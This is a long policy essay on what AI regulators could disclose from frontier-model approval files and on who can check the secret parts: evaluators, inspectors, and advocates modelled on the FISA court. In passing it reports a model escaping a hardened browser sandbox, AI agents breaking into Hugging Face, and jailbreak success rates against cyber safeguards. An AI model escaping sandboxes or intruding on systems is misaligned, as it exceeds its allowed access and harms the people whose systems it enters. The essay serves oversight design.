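In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* listed the kinds of protection the company was adding for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The list includes isolated testing environments, restricted network access and encryption of the weights, but gives no details of how they work. Such a list is safe to publish but almost impossible to evaluate, because a company with mediocre security could write the same one.

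A rating from an independent inspector would be more useful. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels according to the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. A regulator could publish the level a developer had reached, who inspected the developer and when. A poor rating would show thieves which developer was poorly protected, so the developer might get a month or two to improve before publication. The technical details should stay secret until the developer has replaced the system they describe, which could take years.

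### The threshold for a review

Criminals gain very little from knowing what level of ability triggers a review. Developers might gain more, because they could adjust a model to score just below that level. Under Executive Order 14409, the threshold is classified, and Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warns the firm's clients that it may never become public. If officials exempt a model, outsiders can't tell whether it fell below the threshold or its developer had connections to those officials.

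US export controls are the precedent for publishing thresholds. De Mooy cites key lengths for encryption and performance limits for computer hardware, which let companies work out their own obligations. Companies do exploit published thresholds. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and data transfer speed. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had a transfer speed below the limit. But everyone could see how Nvidia had avoided the restriction, and the department rewrote the rule a year later. If a threshold were secret, a developer that learned it from an official could design around it without anyone noticing.

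The comparison is weaker on measurement, because a model's score depends on how hard the testers try, while a chip's speed is on its data sheet. Laws often avoid this difficulty by setting thresholds for the number of computing operations used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure for a frontier model. De Mooy calls such numbers a screen rather than a definition of risk, because better methods or a little extra training can make a model more capable without putting it over the threshold.

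A threshold in words can describe the danger more directly. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* classes a model's cyber capabilities as "Critical" if the model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development. Terms like "many" and "well-defended" leave room for judgment, but OpenAI chose its standard long before it tested Astra, and readers can check whether the company later changes it.

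Readers have caught at least one such change, to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new version sounds harder to meet, and outsiders can argue about that only because both versions were public.

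### The finding and the scores

A regulator should publish its overall finding even if it withholds everything else, because without it nobody can judge the decision. Companies already publish unfavorable findings about their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk of the model acting against its developer's intentions as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and concluded on 1 September that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system, but it doesn't name either product or give instructions.

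Publishing a finding like this could help thieves choose which model to steal. It probably adds little once a model is on sale, because they can read the published rankings or try the model themselves. Developers also publicly compare their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The risk is greater before release, when outsiders have no other way to know. OpenAI announced its first conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it, while it was still tightening security and had paused work that did not meet the new requirements. A regulator could reasonably wait a few weeks for the developer to secure the weights, but should publish the finding before it decides on the release.

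Nobody seems to have traced a theft or an attack to one of these announcements. This is only weak evidence that they are safe, because thieves and attackers don't usually reveal how they chose their targets.

A yes-or-no finding can also hide how close a model came to the threshold. Anthropic concluded in June that Claude Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, but not its CB-2 threshold. gentic.news argues that such thresholds bias companies towards finding them "not crossed". Scores show whether a model fell far short or narrowly missed, and they give an attacker only a rough idea of what the model can do.

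AISI's post on Mythos Preview is a good example of what a government tester can release. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI also published the budget for each attempt, 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and expected better results with a larger budget. It warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The post contains no prompts, commands or working attacks.

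Without such conditions, a score can mislead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version that asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

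A comparison with human experts can matter as much. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and close to them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Published scores also help outsiders check whether a company is exaggerating a danger, perhaps to win stricter rules for its competitors. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI used public evidence to examine the dispute, which would have been impossible if both companies had published only their conclusions. But in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains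 that Google and, less often, Anthropic describe tests and then withhold the results.

### Questions and methods

Test questions are harder to publish safely than scores. A biology question may contain dangerous information, and its reference answer almost certainly does. Even a harmless question loses its value once developers can train on it. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but worried that the model might have seen the material, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws.

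Testers draw out a capability with prompts, software tools and sometimes extra training. Publishing these methods is risky because an attacker could apply them to the same model or a similar one. But outsiders who don't know what the testers tried can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or an inadequate test, so a captured regulator could produce a reassuring result by not trying very hard.

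The three reports that Reed and colleagues examined were among the most detailed of early 2025, but none included a sample question from its biology and chemistry tests or fully explained how the testers drew out the model's abilities. Anthropic's report described one private set of 33 questions so briefly that readers could not tell whether it tested memory for facts or the ability to plan.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise for reports on tests of dangerous capabilities. The developer would publish at least one test question and answer, with the dangerous parts blacked out, and preferably state how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test. The paper's example hides the pathogen, the genetic changes and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see that the question asks for a complete procedure. The developer would also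 state which version of the model it tested, whether the safeguards were switched on, and whether it chose the pass mark before seeing the results. If some detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer would show it to an independent body, which would then vouch for it in the report.

A dispute over bird flu research shows how badly decisions about publishing dangerous details can go without preparation. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US biosecurity board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Flu researchers and health agencies needed some of those details, but no system existed for sharing them only with people who needed them. Participants at a World Health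 Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing everything after a delay. In March, the board reviewed revised papers and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The journals published both in full that year.

Redaction should work better for AI approvals than for the H5N1 ferret experiments in two respects. Scientists wanted the H5N1 mutations so that they could look for them in wild viruses, so redacting them meant withholding the most useful part. Someone checking an AI approval for capture mostly needs the result, not the details of how to reproduce it. Many AI secrets also stay dangerous for less time, because developers can fix a safeguard, while instructions for making a virus may stay dangerous for decades. But the conclusion of the ferret experiments was also dangerous, because it showed that such a virus was possible.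 A published score can likewise encourage an attacker to try something they had assumed wouldn't work. The regulator should therefore recognise that publishing even the bare result carries some risk. It should also decide who will receive the restricted details before it redacts them.

### Weaknesses that somebody can fix

A model's overall failure rate is much safer to publish than a prompt that defeats its safeguards, which attackers can use until the developer blocks it. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. From Astra's rate, a reader can calculate that someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, but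 the calculation shows why a refusal rate that sounds high may not be enough.

The developer can publish the successful prompts after it has fixed the weakness, repeated the test and checked that the prompts don't work on other companies' models. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attacks developed on open models often worked on closed ones too.

Flaws in other people's software are more urgent, because the victims may not know that they are exposed. But if the flaws are kept secret, outsiders can't confirm that the model found anything. Publishing in stages can solve much of this problem. Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 findings on its vulnerability dashboard by 2 November, each with a hash. An entry shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the people who maintain the software. The entry then shows the flaw's severity as well, and the name of the software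 and the type of flaw are added when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash and date stay on the list, so the company can't hide its mistakes by deleting them.

Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each flaw they had hashed within 135 days of reporting it. A deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, but it can also expose users if no patch exists or they haven't installed it. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. A regulator could adopt the same stages and allow extensions for flaws in hospital equipment, for example, provided that it published how many extensions it granted and how long they lasted.

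### Trade secrets

Trade secrets are mostly useful to rivals, not criminals, and outsiders checking for capture rarely need them. The main exceptions are facts that determine whether a rule applies. If the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the regulator should publish whether a model exceeds that threshold, but it can keep the exact figure secret.

The secrecy can usually end after about two years, or on the day of release in the case of a planned release date.

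### When harmless facts add up

Sorting a file item by item can fail because entries that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. *Path to Astra* contains a small example. OpenAI did not name the browser that Astra had broken into, but it disclosed that its newer test used flaws in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome, and that the model had used two previously unknown flaws during this test. A reader could guess that the two unknown flaws were in V8 or something close to it. The harm is probably slight, since skilled attackers already search V8 constantly.

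The same problem shaped a 1999 US law on chemical accidents. About 15,000 chemical plants and similar sites had to estimate how far a worst-case leak would spread and how many people lived within reach. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put the estimates online. Each estimate was useful to a plant's neighbours, but security officials objected that a terrorist could search the complete national database for the site that would endanger the most people. Congress exempted the estimates from ordinary freedom-of-information requests, and the government opened supervised reading rooms for them. Visitors must show identification and may take notes but not copies. They can read the estimates for up to ten sites a month anywhere in the country, as well as for the sites that threaten the area where they live or work.

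The limit slows anyone collecting the data but doesn't stop them. A hundred people sharing their notes could cover 1,000 sites a month and all 15,000 in 15 months. The reading rooms are also a poor model for AI. A resident can copy the important facts about a chemical plant into a notebook, but an expert checking a cyberattack test needs the data, a computer and perhaps several weeks. A frontier model also has no neighbours with an obvious claim to see its file. There are so few frontier developers that hiding the complete list would hardly hinder a thief.

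Officials can also abuse the combination argument, because almost any fact might help someone who already has the right related facts. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which let the agency keep the identities of its sources secret. David Pozen warned in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) that such claims are very hard to disprove and that courts had become too willing to accept them. A regulator that relies on the argument should have to record which entries combine and what they would reveal together. It can keep that record secret while the danger lasts, but an independent reviewer should be able to read it.

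### One approval record, entry by entry

Application 14, the invented case whose contact log recorded a request to drop a cyberattack test, illustrates this. Suppose the regulator opens the file to the public three weeks before its decision. In the table, "now" means the day the file opens.

| Entry | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights, filter and standing instructions | Now | They identify the version without revealing it |
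| Security standard, inspector's name and result | Now | Readers learn that somebody checked, and a thief learns little |
| Inspector's full report, with network diagrams | Restrict | It would guide a thief, and parts of the system will last for years |
| Threshold: at least 2 complete attacks in 10 attempts | Now | Officials set it before testing, so readers can see whether they kept to it |
| Finding: the model reached the threshold | Now | Nobody can judge the decision without it |
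| Score: 4 of 10, filter off, 100 million tokens per attempt | Now | It supports the finding and contains no method |
| Files for the simulated network | Later, when the regulator retires the test | Developers could train on them |
| Prompts and tools that drew out the attacks | Restrict, with a yearly review | They might work on similar models; the hours spent can go out now |
| Biology score, experts' score and one redacted question | Now | Readers can judge the difficulty of the test |
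| The other 47 biology questions, with answers | Restrict | The information could stay dangerous for decades |
| Filter blocked 94% of 2,000 attempts to get round it | Now | The case for release depends on it |
| Three methods that beat the filter | Later, after a fix and a new test | Anyone could use them today |
| Two unpatched flaws in hospital software | Hashes now; details after a patch, or within 135 days | Attackers could use them before hospitals can respond |
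| How the developer trained the filter | Later, after two years | A rival could copy it; the delay can be longer if it would also help attackers |
| A tester's objection that the work needed two more weeks | Now | It reveals no method and could be a sign of pressure |

Before publication, someone should read all the "now" entries together and try to use them in an attack. Suppose the developer has already blogged that the simulated network ran five named programs, only one of which is for hospitals. The words "hospital software" would then reveal which program has the two flaws. The regulator could write "another company's software" until a patch is available and leave the rest of the entry unchanged.

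Eight of the 15 entries can be published in full on the first day, and they give a sceptical reader enough to start questioning the decision. They show that the model reached the threshold, that the case for releasing it therefore depends on a filter that failed 6% of the time, and that one tester wanted more time. Readers can also compare the filter with those on models the regulator has refused.

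Every delayed entry needs a release date or event that somebody outside the regulator can check. An entry withheld until "the developer has fixed the filter" might never be published if the developer decides when the filter is fixed and the regulator doesn't ask. A better rule would release the three methods after six months unless the regulator publishes a new reason for waiting, so that withholding them takes more work than publishing them.

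## Who can check the part the public cannot see?

In the invented file for Application 14, the public can read eight of the 15 entries in full on the first day. A regulator that wanted to do the developer a favour would hide the weak evidence among the other seven. Those entries need a checker who has permission to read them, a reason to look hard and some power to act on what they find. Governments have long made decisions in secret, and the best-documented US example, a court that approves surveillance, gives reason to doubt that an approval will be sound when no opponent can contest it.

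### What secret reasons still do

In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that written reasons discipline officials even when very few people read them. An official who has to justify a decision on paper must collect evidence and get the memo past colleagues in several offices, who may object. Those colleagues also remember the memo, so even a secret reason puts some pressure on the official to treat similar cases alike.

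Officials also write knowing that other people may eventually read their reasons. A later administration can open the archive, a journalist may obtain a leak, and somebody can request the document years afterward. One former CIA lawyer applied what he called the "Washington Post test" by asking how the public would react to seeing the decision in the newspaper.

Deeks compares giving secret reasons with giving none, and thinks public reasons are almost always better than secret ones. She concedes that secret reasons constrain officials only weakly when the readers share the writer's views or have little freedom to object. Justice Department lawyers wrote secret memoranda approving harsh interrogation methods, and other officials relied on them for several years. Some secret reasons are hardly reasons, since an official can justify classifying a document by citing a clause number, which Deeks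 likens to answering a multiple-choice question. The public may also take false comfort from hearing that officials argued carefully in secret.

Writing out reasons makes officials think a decision through, and secrecy weakens this benefit least because it requires no reader. Written reasons can also keep secret decisions consistent, as long as the same people see one case after another. If the NSA director had to write a page on why each model fell above or below the secret threshold, staff would notice when two similar models got opposite decisions.

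It takes a hostile reader to find what the writer left out and to reject a reason that suits everyone at the agency. Colleagues are poor at both because they mostly see the same evidence as the writer, and an official usually knows in advance what they want to hear. If all of that evidence came from the developer, the director's page could be wrong even if it were consistent and carefully argued.

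### What each reader can compel

| Reader | What they can obtain | What they can order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in a public-records case | The withheld records, in private | Release of the records | Rules on the secrecy, not on the approval |
| Security-cleared opposing counsel | Whatever the law or the court lets them see | Nothing, but they can argue and question witnesses | Cannot discuss the secrets with uncleared experts |
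| Inspector general | The agency's own records, and company documents by subpoena | Nothing; they recommend and report | The president can dismiss them |
| Legislative committee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Nothing directly, but legislators control laws and budgets | The majority party decides whether to look |
| Outside technical reviewer | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing | The company or agency can end the access |

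In 1973 the US Supreme Court held that judges in freedom-of-information cases could not inspect classified documents to check whether the classification was justified. Congress gave them that power the next year, overriding President Ford's veto. A judge could therefore read the framework that Protect Democracy is suing for. But judges tend to defer to officials on how much harm disclosure would do. A judge who read Application 14 would also decide only whether the three methods of beating the filter could stay secret, not whether the filter was good enough.

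Lawyers with security clearance can get closer to the decision itself. Since 1997 Britain has used "special advocates" in some deportation cases to read the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the person facing deportation. Once they have read it, they generally cannot talk to that person without permission. US courts have been warier. In 2014 a judge in Chicago ordered the government to show a terrorism defendant's cleared lawyers its application to a secret court for permission to put him under surveillance. No defence lawyer had ever seen such an application, and an appeals court reversed the order. An advocate opposing an AI approval would have no individual client to be cut off from, but the engineers helping them would need clearance too.

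Inspectors general usually have the deepest access to an agency's files, but not every agency has one. The Commerce Department and the NSA do, but White House offices, including the one that refused to release the framework, do not. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

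Congressional committees can require reasons as well as documents. Deeks describes a 2018 defence law that requires the executive to explain to Congress its legal, factual and policy grounds for changing the rules on military force. Congress could require the same kind of explanation for each pre-release review, but it would have to insist on getting it. When an administration cut back its in-person briefings to committees, Deeks urged Congress to oppose the change strongly because it would restrict this kind of reason-giving.

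Companies can sometimes check secret decisions too. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks (2020) argues that as long as the government needs outside parties' help, they can challenge it without revealing any secrets. An AI developer fits this description when officials restrict its model, but it has no reason to challenge a decision in its favour.

### A court that hears one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978. Government lawyers ask one of its judges for permission to watch a suspected spy or terrorist inside the United States. The target doesn't know about the request, and nobody represents them. An AI approval could easily take the same form, with an applicant that holds nearly all the evidence and nobody present to object.

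From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about one in 3,000, according to the Justice Department's yearly counts. Critics called the court a rubber stamp, but the government normally submits a draft about a week early and the court's legal staff send back questions, so the government can revise or drop weak applications before they are counted. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that over three months its questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. Later statistics include some of these changes and withdrawals. Of 1,318 applications in 2018, judges granted 985 as submitted, modified 261, denied 42 in part and denied 30 outright.

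The court was clearly doing more than stamping forms. It still had to rely on the government for its facts.

Congress added outside advocates in 2015. The court keeps a list of at least five people eligible for access to classified information, and must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds it inappropriate. In 2018 advocates argued against the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information on Americans, and the judge found the rules deficient. After an appeal, the FBI had to require its staff to write down a reason before reading the messages such a search turned up. This is close to what Deeks recommends, but court opinions released later describe large numbers of improper searches after the change.

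The advocates mostly argue about law. They are usually absent from ordinary applications, where the question is whether the FBI has its facts right. None took part in the four successive applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, each approved by a different judge.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported at least 17 significant errors or omissions in those four applications. One concerned Page's past relationship with another US agency, to which he had reported some of his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. This relationship made the contacts look less suspicious, but the judges never heard about it. An FBI lawyer had altered an email on this point and later pleaded guilty. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that the agents who prepared the applications had intended to mislead, but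 he also did not get satisfactory explanations for the errors. The department conceded that at least the last two applications had not justified the surveillance.

Horowitz then looked at whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI is supposed to keep a file supporting every factual statement in an application. In March 2020 he reported on a sample of 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not produce the file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, averaging about 20 each.

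Most of these problems were small. The department and the FBI reviewed the 29 applications and eventually reported 209 errors to the court, four of which they considered material. That is only partly reassuring, because they were checking their own work. Horowitz's 2020 check was also limited, since comparing an application with its supporting file cannot reveal evidence that agents left out of both, and omissions were the worst part of the Page case.

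The FBI wrote long reasons under oath, government lawyers reviewed them, and independent judges read them, but the errors remained until an investigator checked the underlying files. It probably mattered that Page had powerful political allies, because an unknown target would have had no way to start such an investigation.

AI approvals differ from surveillance applications in motive and volume. A developer wants permission to sell something, so it has a stronger financial motive to leave things out than an FBI agent does. But the surveillance court has handled several hundred applications a year since 2020, while a regulator of frontier models might handle 20. An inspector could check the evidence behind all 20, and a cleared advocate could oppose each one. An advocate who appeared only for new legal questions would miss omitted test results, which are likely to be the bigger danger.

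### Reviewers inside the AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders read what they withhold from the public. In 2025 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read an unredacted copy of an Anthropic report on whether its model might sabotage the company's work. METR published its own review, which broadly agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy provides for similar reviews of some later risk reports. These reviews tell the public whether someone who read the redacted passages agrees with the conclusion. But the reviewer starts from the company's own argument, much as the surveillance court's judges start from the FBI's.

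Embedded evaluators are supposed to check what the public cannot see by working inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to host them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly pledged the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, follow decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

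OpenAI's first agreements fall well short of that. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce gets access to a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests for six weeks.

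These are still much better than nothing. Transluce can examine the models' raw reasoning, including the reasoning of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code, training data and talks with its engineers, depending on what each review needs.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses them

The companies choose their own reviewers. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to be able to exclude people who might steal from it, but it could use the same veto to exclude a known critic. OpenAI also selects which of its staff Apollo's assessors may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

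AI companies differ in whether they pay their evaluators. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and desks. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic regards this as temporary and wants government or pooled funding in the long run. Anthropic and Accenture were already partners, having run a joint business group since a deal announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

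A company rarely has to dismiss a reviewer, because it can choose not to invite them back. Transluce hopes to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and the two sides have not settled the details. Nobody has suggested that this is affecting Transluce's judgment, but hoping for further work makes it awkward to write a harsh report.

Employees are easier to dismiss, and reviewers depend on them to know where to look. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, staff who aren't sure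 which conversations are safe will probably volunteer less.

### What they may publish

OpenAI's publication terms for outside evaluators improved over 2026. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. From July to August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. Their full 61-page report went to OpenAI, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two groups could not disclose the redactions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

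Transluce has better terms because it controls its own report. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, but Transluce may disclose when removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Such a list would have revealed that the hypothetical developer in an earlier example gave a laboratory four days of testing instead of ten. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to a public official.

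Apollo's six-person team can publish two reports over four months, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that refusal. Requiring confirmation filters out gossip, but it also lets the company block testimony that no document supports.

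Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, weeks after endorsing the evaluators' independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports.

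### The company or the regulator?

All of these reviews examine a company, not whether officials treated it fairly, so they could all miss a captured regulator. The blogger thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments even checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo could still help an honest regulator that has heard only the developer's side, because their findings are evidence the developer did not write. How much they help depends on who chose the question. METR's alignment assessment will cover a single large training run at OpenAI, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. If a regulator treated that assessment as general assurance of safety, it would again be relying on the company's choices, even though the assessment came from METR.

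An evaluator with employee-level access could also read the company's records of its dealings with officials, such as a request to drop a test. Those records would be a good check on the regulator's contact log. Companies are unlikely to volunteer this access, so a legislature would have to require it. Someone else, such as an inspector general, needs to read the regulator's own file, and neither the regulator nor the company should appoint that person.

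### Capturing the reviewers

Some of the best evidence on captured reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution auditors whom factories normally hired and paid (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

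AI regulators could copy all three changes, although random assignment works less well when there are so few competent reviewers. A smokestack reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer. A central fund seems the easiest change to arrange and would remove the most obvious pressure.

Evaluators face pressures other than money. Reuters reports that the AI companies were discussing a ban on evaluators working at two companies at once. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator that can serve only one developer at a time has more to lose by offending it. Goodfire, whose main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for over $5 billion. The refusal suggests independence, but a reviewer that might sell itself to the company it reviews has an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI's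 *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also helps define good reviewing. The company's experience is useful, but a developer that helps write the standard for its reviewers can leave out questions it would rather not answer.

An honest reviewer can also run out of time, so a developer could overwhelm one with material without withholding anything. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents, after the agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, had six days on site. There was so much material that the researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

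### Numbers that would let outsiders notice

A regulator can publish facts about secret reviews without revealing anything about model weights or attacks. Any of these facts can raise suspicion and still have an innocent explanation.

| Public fact | A pattern worth questioning | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews begun, with approvals, changes, refusals and withdrawals | Years without a refusal or a condition | Developers fix problems before they apply |
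| Dissents by staff or reviewers, and how many the director overruled | Dissents stop after a new director arrives | The tests have become clearer |
| Days from first access to decision | One developer's models always pass fastest | They are small updates to tested models |
| Access that reviewers requested and did not get | Refusals cluster around one subject | The subject is unusually sensitive |
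| Who appointed and paid each reviewer | The same reviewer returns to the same developer for years | Few others have the skill |
| Files checked against the underlying evidence, and errors found | Most errors favour the applicant | Applicants supply most of the facts |

There are so few frontier models that approval outcomes alone will show little about how strict a regulator is. A regulator that approved 20 models in a row might be lenient, but a strict one that refuses 14% of models on average would also do this by chance about one time in 20. Dissents and refused requests for access are more useful because a single one can be worth investigating.

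The last row matters most. For more than three decades, critics and defenders of the surveillance court argued about its approval rate, which could not have shown what was missing from the applications. They learned more from Horowitz's check of 29 files, and a regulator could publish the same kind of count every year without naming an AI model.
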